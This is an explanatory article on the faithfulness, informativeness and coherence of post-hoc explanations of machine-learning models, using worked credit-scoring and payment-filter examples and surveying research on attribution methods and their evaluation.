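# Faithfulness and coherence of explanations of AI models

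## What an explanation of a model claims to describe

An explanation of an AI model is a simplified description of how the model reaches its outputs. Models that learn from data can have millions or billions of numerical parameters, and nobody can tell from those numbers why a particular loan application failed. Researchers in explainable AI (XAI) therefore develop methods that reduce a model's behaviour to something a person can understand, such as a rule or a list of the inputs that mattered most. Lenders use these explanations to give applicants reasons for a refusal, doctors use them to judge whether a diagnosis rests on relevant evidence, and developers use them to trace errors. The explanations always leave something out, and readers can seldom tell what.

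Many of these methods are post hoc, meaning a separate procedure produces the explanation after the model is trained. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024), a survey of more than 110 explanation methods for language-processing models, also distinguishes local from global explanations. A local explanation covers one output for one input, as a letter of refusal does, while a global explanation covers the model's behaviour over all its inputs.

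### Three explanations of one refusal

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives a credit-scoring example. The model computes an applicant's log-odds of default, a score that rises with the probability that she will fail to repay. The example compares her with a reference applicant whom the lender approves. Past delinquency adds 3 points to the score, and a run of recent credit inquiries adds 2.5. A short credit history and high utilisation (borrowing close to one's credit limit) add 4 points together, but neither adds anything alone. An applicant with all four factors therefore scores 9.5 points above the reference applicant. The example has no cutoff, so suppose that the lender refuses anyone who scores more than 6 points above the reference applicant.

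A feature attribution gives each input a number for its contribution to the output. One common choice is the Shapley value, which the SHAP software estimates. A factor's Shapley value is how much the score rises when the refused applicant's factor replaces the reference applicant's, averaged over every order in which the factors can be switched one at a time. Delinquency adds 3 in every order. High utilisation adds 4 if the short history has already been switched in and 0 if it has not. The history comes first in half of the orders, so the average for high utilisation is 2.

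| Factor | Shapley value | Score if only this factor is corrected | Decision then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delinquency | 3 | 6.5 | refuse |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 7 | refuse |
| Short credit history | 2 | 5.5 | approve |
| High utilisation | 2 | 5.5 | approve |

The four values add up to 9.5 because they divide the gap between this applicant and the reference applicant. They don't show what would happen if she changed something. US law requires a lender that refuses credit to state its "principal reasons". On this ranking, a notice with room for two reasons would name delinquency and inquiries, but correcting either one alone would still leave her without a loan. The division also depends on who the reference applicant is. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo illustrated their method for writing such notices using a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each predictor as the reference.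 Shanklin and colleagues, who examine that method, argue for a reference close to the approval line, because the notice should direct applicants to where they fell short of qualifying.

A counterfactual explanation names a small change to the input that would have changed the output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of an applicant who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 but would have received it with £45,000. The paper's definition holds all other variables constant and prefers the smallest change that would alter the output. The lender would have approved the applicant in the table if their utilisation had been ordinary and everything else had stayed the same. A longer credit history would also have led to approval. Deciding which of these changes is smaller means comparing years with percentages,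 which have no natural common scale.

The counterfactual makes a claim about how the decision depends on facts about the applicant. Wachter and colleagues say explicitly that a counterfactual does not convey the model's internal logic. This one also omits the delinquency, the largest item in the attribution. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, point out that an applicant who receives such helpful advice may never learn which other features counted heavily against her. They add that real actions rarely change only one feature. Someone who takes a better-paid job to raise his income also resets his length of employment, and may find that the new income is no longer enough.

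A surrogate model is a simple model that someone fits to imitate the complex one. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, a method that does this near a single input. LIME creates altered copies of the input, records the model's output for each, gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, and fits a short weighted sum of features to the results. Formally, it looks for the simple model *g* that minimises *L*(*f*, *g*, *π*) + Ω(*g*), where *L* measures how badly *g* matches the complex model *f* on copies weighted by their closeness *π*, and Ω penalises complexity. A surrogate can also take the form of if-else rules, one of the types that Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) list in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*

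A surrogate rule for the refusal might be "refuse anyone with a short history and high utilisation". It gives the model's answer for this applicant and for everyone who differs from her in exactly one of the four factors. Across all 16 combinations of factors, it is wrong once. An applicant with only a short history and high utilisation scores 4 and the lender approves her, but the rule would refuse her. Someone who offers a surrogate claims that its outputs match the model's within some region, but makes no claim about how the model arrives at those outputs. This rule, for example, omits delinquency and inquiries.

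So the attribution points to delinquency, the counterfactual to utilisation, and the rule to a combination, although all three describe the same refusal correctly. Each answers a different question. An explanation's scope is the set of questions it can answer correctly. Readers easily go beyond that scope because the form of an explanation does not fix its claim, as Shanklin and colleagues argue. A reader can take a list of attributions as a forecast of how the score would change, a ranking, or a selection of a few important features. The attribution in the table is wrong if it is read as advice on what to correct first.

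### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two qualities that earlier work had often treated as one. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either without the other. For example, if developers train a text generator on human-written explanations and attach it to a model, it will produce convincing reasons, but nothing ensures that the model used them.

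Asking people whether an explanation looks right measures only plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation. Even a measured improvement in people's work does not show that an explanation is faithful. In their thought experiment, a system highlights random meaningful words when its output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users learn to accept the answers with highlighted words and perform better, even though the highlights are unrelated to how the system decided. This matters in practice because developers do select for plausibility. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) cites a review of papers from 2014 to 2020 that proposed new methods. Of the 181 papers with a quantitative evaluation, 68 used plausibility as a criterion.

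Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that she takes to be the model's reasoning. Without an explanation, she would know that she lacked the grounds for the prediction, and could discount it or ask for more. The false explanation gives her the wrong grounds and removes her motive to look further. In lending, an innocuous reason could hide a protected characteristic that drove the decision. Lyu and colleagues report work from 2020 that demonstrated such concealment of race and gender in tasks that included credit prediction. The argument depends on what the reader would have done without the explanation, because a judge who would have followed the prediction blindly loses less from a false explanation than one who would have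 been cautious.

Faithfulness comes in degrees. A description shorter than the model must lose information, so for some inputs it will give a different output from the model, as the surrogate rule did for one combination in 16. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use, though tests of faithfulness can give conflicting results.

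A faithful explanation does not guarantee a correct understanding. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) studied models in which one component selects words from a text and a second component makes the prediction from those words alone. The selected words count as a faithful explanation by the usual standard, since the predictor saw nothing else. But the selector could encode the answer in its selection, for example by choosing words near the beginning of the text for one class and near the end for the other. Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier to guess a model's decisions from only the positions of the selected words. For one such model, the classifier was right 69 per cent of the time on film reviews, against 50 per cent by chance. This does not show that the predictor used the code, but the usual standard does not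 rule that out.

### Stated trust, reliance and warranted trust

Much of the interest in explanations comes from the hope that they will make people trust AI systems. "Trust" can mean stated trust, which is what people report when asked, or reliance, which is acting on a system's output regardless of what one says about it. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) treats trust as an attitude that questionnaires can measure and reliance as behaviour that researchers have to observe, for instance by recording how far people move their own estimates towards the system's advice. The two can diverge, even within one experiment. A loan officer, for example, may call a scoring model untrustworthy and still approve every application it scores highly. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of empirical work, found discrepancies between self-reports and behaviour across several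 studies.

Neither measure shows whether the trust is deserved. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, observe that trust presupposes risk. The loan officer risks a default by the applicant, who risks being refused a loan she deserves. They define trust in relation to a "contract", something specific that the system should do, such as predict correctly or avoid racial discrimination. Trust is warranted when the system's ability to keep the contract causes it. Trust that comes from a polished interface is unwarranted, even if the system always keeps the contract.

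The definition comes with a test, which is to measure people's trust, make the model better or worse, and measure their trust again. The part of the trust that changes with the model's quality is warranted. By this test, an explanation that raises trust equally in a good model and a poor one has added only unwarranted trust, even if its readers are satisfied. A useful explanation might well lower trust in a poor model. It might also make trust more selective. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues describe a credit model that is no more accurate than chance overall but is more often right for certain groups. An explanation that reveals this pattern lets a user know when to believe the model.

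### From several explanations to one account

People often have more than one explanation of a system. These may come from several methods describing one decision, as in the table and the surrounding paragraphs, or from one method describing several decisions. For example, a second applicant might have a long credit history but otherwise match the first. Her Shapley value for high utilisation is 0, where the first applicant's was 2, because the model treats the two differently, though someone who sees both letters might suspect a mistake. In other cases the difference comes from the explanation method, which may sample its altered inputs at random. *Why do explanations fail?* (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) traces apparent contradictions to both causes, and adds that different methods can conflict even when each is faithful, because each formalises "a good explanation" differently.

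Researchers may also explain several behaviours of one system separately, such as how a language model adds numbers, translates, or declines a harmful request. These explanations may not share any inputs or outputs, so comparing them requires more than comparing their lists of features.

Explanations are consistent when they can all be true of the same model. The three explanations of the refusal are consistent as long as each is applied only within its scope. If someone takes the surrogate rule to cover every applicant, it contradicts the approval of the woman who scores 4. Consistency is a weak requirement, though, because explanations of unrelated behaviours almost always meet it, and a set of false explanations can too.

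A coherent account requires more: a single description from which the separate explanations follow and which also predicts new cases. Without the second condition, a list of the explanations joined by "and" would qualify. For the loan model such an account exists. Let each letter be 1 if the applicant has the factor and 0 if not:

score = 4 × H × U + 3 × D + 2.5 × I, with refusal above 6,

where H is a short history, U high utilisation, D delinquency and I recent inquiries. Anyone with this formula can compute the Shapley values, find the counterfactuals and see where the surrogate rule holds. The formula also succeeds where the separate explanations fail. Consider an applicant who has every factor except the short history. Adding up the first applicant's Shapley values for her remaining factors gives 7.5, a refusal, but the model scores her at 5.5 and the lender approves. Here the formula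 was known from the start. Someone who has only the explanations must work backwards, and more than one formula may fit them.

All the explanations so far relate inputs to outputs. Other researchers look inside the network for a circuit, a subset of components and connections that they believe produces a particular behaviour. Their basic tool is ablation, in which they switch off a component, or replace its activity with a neutral value, and observe what changes. If the loan model were a neural network, a proposed circuit might consist of the units that respond to a short history combined with high utilisation. Ablating them should lower the score by 4 for applicants with both factors and leave all other scores unchanged. Researchers need such interventions because a network can hold information that it never uses. Lyu and colleagues give the example of a translation model that encodes a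 sentence's grammatical structure without necessarily using it to translate.

This raises the questions of how uncertainty about faithfulness affects people's trust, and whether separate explanations of one system's decisions and behaviours can form a coherent account. The refused applicant faces both. She cannot run the lender's model, which the lender has commercial reasons to keep hidden, but she can get a second explanation and see whether it fits the first. This is a weak substitute for checking an explanation against the model, because two methods may share an error, and two faithful explanations may name different factors, as hers did. More explanations would help, but the lender controls how many she can get, and Barocas and colleagues observe that a large and varied enough set would eventually risk revealing the model itself.

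## Theory: when several explanations can be true of one model

As with the loan refusal, attributions that give different numbers for one decision can all be true. A model with two features, small enough to check by hand, shows this. Suppose a bank's filter flags a payment if the amount is unusual (feature A) or the recipient is new (feature B). With inputs written as (A, B), the filter outputs 1 (flag) for (1,1), (1,0) and (0,1), and 0 (no flag) for (0,0).

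### Three reports on one flagged payment

Suppose a payment has both features, (1,1), and the baseline is an ordinary payment, (0,0). One way to measure how much A mattered is to remove it and leave B in place. The output stays at 1, so the importance of A is 1 − 1 = 0. Another way is to add A alone to the ordinary payment. The output goes from 0 to 1, so the importance of A is 1 − 0 = 1. Each method gives B the same importance as A.

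The Shapley value averages the contributions of A and B over the two orders in which they can be added. A adds 1 if it is added first and 0 if it is added after B, so it gets (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, and B gets the same.

None of these reports is faulty, though someone who received them without the arithmetic might well conclude that at least two were. The zeros mean that the filter would still have flagged the payment if A alone or B alone had been removed. The ones mean that either feature would have been enough by itself. The Shapley values divide the total rise of 1 equally between the two features because they play identical roles.

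In a payment with an unusual amount and a familiar recipient, (1,0), feature B has its baseline value, so it contributes nothing in either order, while A raises the output from 0 to 1. The Shapley values are therefore 1 for A and 0 for B. A's Shapley value has doubled, although feature A is the same in both payments and the filter has not changed.

No additive formula with fixed weights, such as *c* + *u*A + *v*B, can match the filter on all four inputs, because it must give A the same effect whether or not B is present, and in the filter A matters only when B is absent. The input (0,0) requires *c* = 0, and the inputs (1,0) and (0,1) then require *u* = 1 and *v* = 1, so the formula gives 2 for (1,1), where the filter outputs 1. The rule "flag if either feature is present" is right for all four inputs, and all the reports can be calculated from it. It is a coherent account of this model,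 but nobody could reach it by adding or averaging the attributions.

### Attributions as local approximations

The disagreement between the three reports is one case of a more general pattern. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that, like LIME, seven other popular attribution methods fit a linear formula around one input. They include a version of SHAP and several methods based on gradients (the rates at which the output changes as each feature changes). The methods differ in which altered inputs they use (the neighbourhood) and in how they penalise errors (the loss). Each method returns the formula *g* that minimises the average of ℓ(*f*, *g*, *x*₀, ξ), where *f* is the model, *x*₀ the input, ξ a random alteration from the neighbourhood and ℓ the loss. LIME and SHAP switch features on and off and penalise the squared error. SmoothGrad, a gradient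 method, adds small random amounts to numerical features and matches the slopes of *g* to those of *f*. The scheme does not cover a few well-known methods, such as Grad-CAM for images.

The reports on the payment (1,1) follow this pattern. Each gives the weights of an additive formula that fits some of the four inputs.

| Report | Weights for A and B | Formula | Inputs it suits | Where it fails |
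|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one feature | 0, 0 | 1 | (1,1), (1,0), (0,1) | gives 1 instead of 0 at (0,0) |
| Add one feature | 1, 1 | A + B | (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) | gives 2 instead of 1 at (1,1) |
| Shapley | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5A + 0.5B | (0,0), (1,1) | gives 0.5 instead of 1 at (1,0) and (0,1) |

The Shapley formula must match the model exactly when all features are present and when none are, and it matches the model as closely as it can when only some are.

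Han and colleagues prove that some failure of this kind is unavoidable. However well a formula fits in one neighbourhood, there is another where its worst error is at least as large as the worst error the best available formula makes over all inputs. For the payment filter, the best additive formula is 0.25 + 0.5A + 0.5B, which is off by 0.25 at every input. Any additive explanation of the filter must therefore be off by at least 0.25 somewhere. The theorem does not imply any error when the model is itself additive, since one formula can then be right everywhere.

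Even for an additive model, methods can disagree because they report on different scales. Suppose a lender's score rises by 2 points for each year of credit history and by 5 points for each savings account, and an applicant has ten years of history and one account. A method that reports slopes gives 2 and 5, which ranks savings first. A method that multiplies each slope by the applicant's value for that feature gives 20 and 5, which ranks history first. Han and colleagues recommend methods that return the model's weights in such a case, but the second ranking is also accurate if the question is how many points each feature added to the applicant's score.

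The choice of neighbourhood affects tests of explanations too. Han and colleagues trained a neural network to predict life expectancy from national statistics and explained its predictions for 100 cases. They then altered the features that each method had rated least important, which should hardly change the prediction if the ratings are good. When they set those features to zero, LIME, SHAP and the gradient methods that multiply by the input did best. When they added random noise instead, SmoothGrad and plain gradients did best. Comparing methods with only one such test therefore favours the methods that use the same alterations as the test.

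### What an attribution cannot establish

Readers of an attribution often want to know which way the output would move if a feature changed a little. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether readers can infer this from attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its values add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, for a model that is a sum of separate functions of each feature, it gives each feature the value it would have if its own function were the whole model. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which averages the slopes along a straight path from the baseline to the input.

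Two models that use only income can both score a baseline applicant on £20,000 at 0 and an applicant on £40,000 at 1. Completeness then requires an attribution of 1 for income in both models. In one, the score rises steadily with income, so a small raise would help the second applicant. In the other, the score peaks at £35,000 and is falling at £40,000, so the same raise would hurt her. The attribution is the same because it measures the total change in score from the baseline, not how the score would change if she earned more.

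Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this can happen for any behaviour a user might want to detect. For any behaviour near the input and any attribution value, some model in the class has both. A user might try to tell rising models from falling ones by the attribution alone. The user's success rates on the rising model and the falling model that are hardest to recognise can't add up to more than 1, which is the total a coin toss achieves.

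The proof assumes that the feature varies continuously around the input and that the baseline includes some cases outside the range the user asks about. It also assumes that the class of possible models contains functions that behave in the specified way near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this last condition.

The payment filter has only yes-or-no features, so the theorem does not cover it, but it has the same weakness. A stricter filter might flag a payment only if both features are present. For the payment (1,1), the feature added second would then contribute 1 and the feature added first would contribute 0, so the Shapley values would again be 0.5 and 0.5. Removing one feature would clear the payment under the stricter filter but not under the original one. A customer who sees only the Shapley values cannot tell which filter the bank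 uses.

The theorem concerns the hardest models in a class, so it does not show how often attributions mislead in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues show that, for a family of very simple one-feature models, the sign of the attribution disagrees with the true slope in at least a quarter of cases. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets and varied individual features by up to a tenth of their range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing at identifying the direction of the effect and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on tabular data, but on images all the methods were comparable to guessing.

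Several cases fall outside this result. Attributions identify a linear model correctly. A gradient correctly predicts the effect of a small enough change, because the slope at a point doesn't depend on a distant baseline. Developers can also build in constraints that help. If a lender designs its model so that the score can never fall as income rises, the applicant already knows the direction of income's effect. Anyone who can run the model can change the feature and look at the result, which Bilodeau and colleagues recommend once the user has settled on a definite question. A lender or an auditor can do this, but a refused applicant usually can't.

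### When an explanation narrows down the model

In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) address the wider question of whether an explanation reveals anything about the model beyond the output itself. They start with a class of models that might have produced the decision. Learning the output rules out some of them, and learning the explanation may rule out more. They call an explanation informative if the set of remaining models is less complex than before. To compare the sets, they use Rademacher complexity, a standard measure of how well a set of models can match random labels at randomly chosen inputs.

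The payment filter could follow any of 16 rules that turn two yes-or-no features into a yes-or-no output, and 8 of these flag the payment (1,1). The Shapley values of 0.5 and 0.5 fit only two of the 8, "either feature" and "both features". The values of 0 from removing each feature also fit only two, "either feature" and "flag everything". Only "either feature" fits both explanations, so together they identify the rule even though they give different values for each feature. The values of 1 from adding each feature identify it on their own.

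In large classes of models, however, explanations can be uninformative in the sense Günther and colleagues define. They prove that this is true of gradients if the model could be any differentiable function with bounded outputs, because such a function can have any slope at the applicant's exact position and behave differently a short distance away. SHAP values depend on much more of the input space, but they are still uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth. A decision tree splits cases by their feature values, and with enough splits it can fit any finite set of cases in regions so small that they don't affect the SHAP values. The result holds even for sums of single-feature trees, where SHAP correctly recovers each feature's contribution.

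An explanation can therefore be faithful and still uninformative. Günther and colleagues give the extreme example of an "explanation" that just repeats the model's output. It is accurate and depends on the model, but the reader already knows the output.

An explanation can be made informative in two ways. One is to know that the model is simple. SHAP values become informative for trees of limited depth, and gradients for functions whose slopes are bounded and can't change too quickly. The other is to attach a guarantee about a whole region to the explanation. A rule that holds without exception for everyone it covers is informative even when the model could be a tree of any depth. So is a counterfactual with a guarantee that no smaller change would have altered the decision, because this fixes the outcome for everyone close to the applicant. Ordinary software searches for a nearby case with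 a different outcome but doesn't give this guarantee, and Günther and colleagues show that these weaker counterfactuals are uninformative for large classes of models.

A weak counterfactual can still be useful to the person who receives it. An applicant who learns that the lender would have approved her with a higher income and no other changes has true information that she may be able to act on. The formal measure gives this counterfactual no weight because a random sample of applicants will almost never include someone in exactly the position it describes. Günther and colleagues conclude that nobody can deduce "any tangible information" from current explanations unless the developer vouches that the model is simple or the explanation is stable. That conclusion is too strong for the applicant's purpose, but it is a fair warning to an auditor who wants to know how the lender treats everyone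 else.

Günther and colleagues argue that if each explanation is uninformative, any number of them will be uninformative together. For example, a flexible enough function can match a model's reported gradients at a thousand points and still differ from the model between them. Two reports were enough for the payment filter only because there were so few rules to choose from. Without some limit on what the model could be, more letters of the same kind won't help the applicant work out the lender's formula. Günther and colleagues' definition depends only on whether complexity falls at all, and they leave the question of how much information a useful explanation contains for later work.

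### Rules that must not both apply

Explanations in the form of rules allow a more direct check, because each rule applies to a definite set of cases. *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers*, by Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui (2024), examines methods that explain a decision by a few of the applicant's features that always go with that decision in a sample of cases. One property the paper considers is coherence, which requires that if two decisions have different outcomes, no possible input fits the explanations of both.

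Suppose a lender's model approves applications, refuses them or refers them to a loan officer. The sample contains three past applicants. Ana has a guarantor, no past default and a regular income, and the model approved her. Ben has no guarantor, a past default and a regular income, and the model refused him. Cara has no guarantor, no past default and an irregular income, and the model referred her. The obvious explanations are "she has a guarantor" for Ana and "he has defaulted before" for Ben. Each holds throughout the sample, but a fourth applicant might have both a guarantor and a past default. She would have a sufficient reason for approval and a sufficient reason for refusal.

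The model will give her only one answer, so at least one of the explanations is false as a general statement about the model. People who see only the explanations can work this out without running the model, so incoherence is valuable evidence for them, although it does not show which explanation is false.

Choosing different short reasons can't repair the problem in this sample. Each applicant has only two minimal reasons, meaning reasons that would also cover an applicant with another outcome if any part were dropped. One is the presence of the applicant's special feature, and the other is the absence of the other two special features. For Ana these are "guarantor" and "no default and a regular income". With three applicants and two kinds of reason, at least two applicants must get the same kind. Coherence then fails for someone who has both features if the two reasons cite presence, or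 for someone who has none of the three if they cite absence.

Amgoud and colleagues prove in general that no method can always produce an explanation from the applicant's own features, keep every explanation minimal and keep them all coherent. They also show that a method always gives an explanation and stays coherent exactly when it draws all its explanations from a single set that covers every case in the sample and contains no clash. These methods give up minimality. They also give up completeness, which here means listing every reason that holds in the sample, because some of those reasons clash.

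Requiring coherence can make explanations much less informative. In a dataset of 101 zoo animals, "gives milk" is enough to explain why the antelope counts as a mammal, and "has feathers" why the crow counts as a bird, but an imaginary animal with both features would then count as both. When Amgoud and colleagues allowed only reasons that clash with no other valid reason, the shortest explanation they report for the antelope lists 14 of its 16 features. A method that repeats an applicant's whole application back to her is also coherent but tells her nothing.

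A lender could avoid clashes by checking each reason against every possible applicant instead of a sample, because two reasons that guarantee different outcomes can never apply to the same person. But this check takes far too long for a black-box model with many features. Amgoud and colleagues suggest a faster method: fit a decision tree that matches the model on the whole sample, and take the explanations from the tree. These explanations will be coherent because they all describe the same tree, but they may be unfaithful to the model because the tree may differ from it outside the sample.

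### Measuring how often explanations hold

Coherence gives every possible kind of applicant equal weight, even kinds that never occur in practice. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, propose two measures that take account of how common each kind of case is. Consistency is the probability that another case with the same explanation gets the same decision. Sufficiency is the probability that another case to which the explanation applies gets the same decision, even if the system explained that case differently. A system's overall score on each measure is the average over the cases that arise in practice.

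Imagine that 50 loan applicants have a guarantor. The lender approves 40 of them, with the explanation "has a guarantor", and refuses the other 10, with the explanation "has defaulted before". Everyone who received the explanation "has a guarantor" got a loan, so its consistency is 1. But it is true of all 50 applicants, and only 40 got a loan, so its sufficiency is 0.8. If the lender moved into a region where half of the applicants with guarantors had defaulted before, sufficiency would fall to 0.5 with no change in the model or the explanations. Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that users may need to reassess faithfulness wherever they deploy a system.

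SHAP has perfect consistency because its values add up to the output minus a constant, so two cases with the same values must have the same output. LIME has no such guarantee. But perfect consistency can mean very little. In the payment filter, each of the four inputs has its own pair of Shapley values, so no two inputs share an explanation and there is nothing to compare. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that outsiders cannot verify the measures unless explanations repeat often enough. They don't calculate sufficiency for SHAP or LIME, because it is often unclear which other cases a list of numbers applies to.

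Applicants could try such checks themselves by comparing letters. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies an auditor or a group of users who pool a provider's decisions and explanations and look for inconsistencies. It proves upper and lower bounds on the number of queries this requires.

### One account or several

Philosophers of science have long disagreed about whether explanations should be unified. Michael Friedman (1974), in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, argued that science increases understanding by reducing the number of independent facts that people must accept. For example, the theory that gases consist of moving molecules accounts for several gas laws that people would otherwise have to accept separately. Philip Kitcher (1981), in *Explanatory Unification*, counted patterns of argument instead of facts. In his view, the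 best explanations belong to the set that derives the most conclusions from the fewest patterns. He also required the patterns to be stringent enough that they could not fit every possible conclusion. "The model calculated it" would fail this requirement as an explanation of a lender's decision, because it could be given for any decision the lender makes.

The payment filter fits this view well. The three kinds of report each give two numbers for each of four inputs, and all 24 numbers follow from one short rule. The rule also shows why the numbers differ, which none of the reports does.

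Pluralists doubt that such a rule is always available, or that it is always the best explanation. In *Idealization and the Aims of Science* (2017), Angela Potochnik argues that most phenomena involve many causal patterns. An explanation describes the pattern that matters to a particular audience and deliberately distorts or leaves out the rest, so people with different interests need different explanations. In their introduction to *Scientific Pluralism* (2006), Stephen Kellert, Helen Longino and C. Kenneth Waters hold that some phenomena may need several approaches that can't be combined into one. They leave open whether a single complete account exists, and think this should be investigated case by case.

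These philosophers were writing about the natural world. A trained model differs in that a complete description of it already exists in its code and parameters. Every true statement about how its outputs depend on its inputs follows from that description, so true explanations of this sort can't contradict one another, however different they look. We don't know whether a single description could unify them and still be short enough for a person to use. A pluralist can accept that the explanations are consistent and still expect that no such unifying description exists for a large network.

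Under pluralism, explanations that seem to disagree can all be true if the disagreement disappears once we state in full the question each one answers. Examples are the zeros and ones for the payment (1,1), and attributions that use different baselines or scales. A count of how often methods disagree therefore does not show how often they are wrong. Pluralism does not settle which true explanation a person should receive. A lender with several accurate rankings could send the least embarrassing one, but an applicant who wants to know what to change could legitimately complain.

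Some explanations conflict even after their claims are clarified. If one explanation implies that removing A would clear the payment and another implies that it would not, one of them is false. Likewise, if two rules predict different decisions for the same applicant, or two runs of one method with identical settings give different estimates of the same Shapley value, at least one is wrong. Two reports that attribute a behaviour to different circuits in a network can both be true, since both circuits could contribute to it. But if each report presents its circuit as the whole mechanism, at the same level of detail, they conflict even if they serve different purposes. Researchers then need a test that distinguishes the two circuits. If both circuits pass every available test, researchers can't identify the mechanism from that evidence.

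## Measurements and interviews: how often explanation methods disagree

When two explanations of the same model conflict, researchers seldom know the right answer, so they use indirect tests to find out which is faithful. Each of these tests can give misleading results.

### Deleting the important features

A common test is to delete the features that an explanation ranks highest and measure how much worse the model performs. If the ranking is faithful, performance should fall quickly. For images, the explanation is usually a saliency map, which scores every pixel by importance. Researchers replace the highest-scoring pixels with a uniform colour.

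A photograph with most of its pixels missing is unlike anything the model saw in training, so the model may fail for that reason alone. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured this effect on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. Their network classified 76.68 per cent of the intact photographs correctly, but only 0.5 per cent after they replaced 90 per cent of the pixels at random. New networks trained on photographs with the same proportion of pixels replaced got 63.53 per cent right. The remaining pixels still held most of the information, so the first network failed mainly because the pictures were unfamiliar.

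Hooker and colleagues propose training new networks on the altered images before measuring the loss of accuracy. By this test, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop (a gradient method that discards negative values as it works back through the network) were no better than a random ranking of pixels on three image collections. Without retraining, all of them had seemed to work. Two methods clearly beat the random ranking, one that averages the squares of many noisy estimates and one that takes their variance.

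*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) objects to retraining because the retrained network is a different model, so the result may not hold for the original. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, describe how this can go wrong. Suppose a model uses only one of two equally informative features. If that feature is deleted and the model is retrained, the new model can use the other feature and be just as accurate. The test then counts the deleted feature as unimportant, although the original model used nothing else. Hooker and colleagues expect accuracy to drop sharply once every copy of the information is gone, so they delete features in stages and look for the drop. This can show that the features are redundant, but not which of them the original model used.

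The test without retraining also fails when features are redundant. The payment filter from the previous section needs only one of its two features, so if a payment has both, whichever one the researcher deletes first appears useless.

### Randomising the model's weights

If an explanation stays the same when the model changes, it can't be describing the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and comparing the saliency maps before and after. The maps from Guided Backprop hardly changed, even when all the weights were random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without a trained model. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test because their maps did change.

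After Adebayo and colleagues randomised several layers, the Integrated Gradients map for one photograph of a bird still showed the bird's outline. But the map's correlation with the original, taking into account whether each pixel counted for or against the prediction, fell to zero almost at once. Someone judging the maps by eye would have missed this change.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on shuffled labels, so it could only memorise its training images. Guided Backprop still highlighted most of the handwritten digit it was given, producing a map that would look reasonable to a person checking it.

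A method can fail these tests because of the task. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a correct map of a trained network should highlight it, and a map of an untrained network may well do the same. They therefore built tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, each image contained two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backprop highlighted both photographs for the untrained network and only the espresso for the trained one, so it passed this test.

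Yona and Greenfeld accept that an explanation should depend on the model, but doubt that this requirement is strict enough to separate good methods from bad ones. A method that turned the weights into meaningless numbers would satisfy it too.

### Planting a known rule

Researchers can also build a model whose rule they already know. Zhou and colleagues took photographs of two similar bird species and assigned the labels at random, so the birds themselves didn't predict the label. They then altered every photograph that had been given one particular label, for example by adding a watermark or blurring part of it. Of the 100 networks they trained, 70 labelled more than 95 per cent of such images correctly, so those networks must have been relying on the alteration.

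A faithful map of these networks would put almost all its weight on the altered region. None of the five methods tested did this consistently. SHAP came closest, with an average of 69 per cent of its weight in the right region, but that region covered 40 per cent of the image, so an evenly weighted map would have put 40 per cent there. The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence, even though the network used its absence to assign the other label.

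A similar test on beer reviews changed every article to "the" for one label and to "a" for the other. Zhou and colleagues then examined attention weights, the numbers a text network uses to combine information from different words. People sometimes read these weights as an explanation. The articles made up 7.9 per cent of the words and received 8.6 per cent of the attention, although the network needed them to predict the label.

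This kind of test works only if the model has no other way to reach the answer. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) planted backgrounds behind dogs and birds and found that attributions emphasised the background. Zhou and colleagues trained a model on the same images and found that it could also be accurate using the animals alone, so an attribution that highlighted the animal could also be correct.

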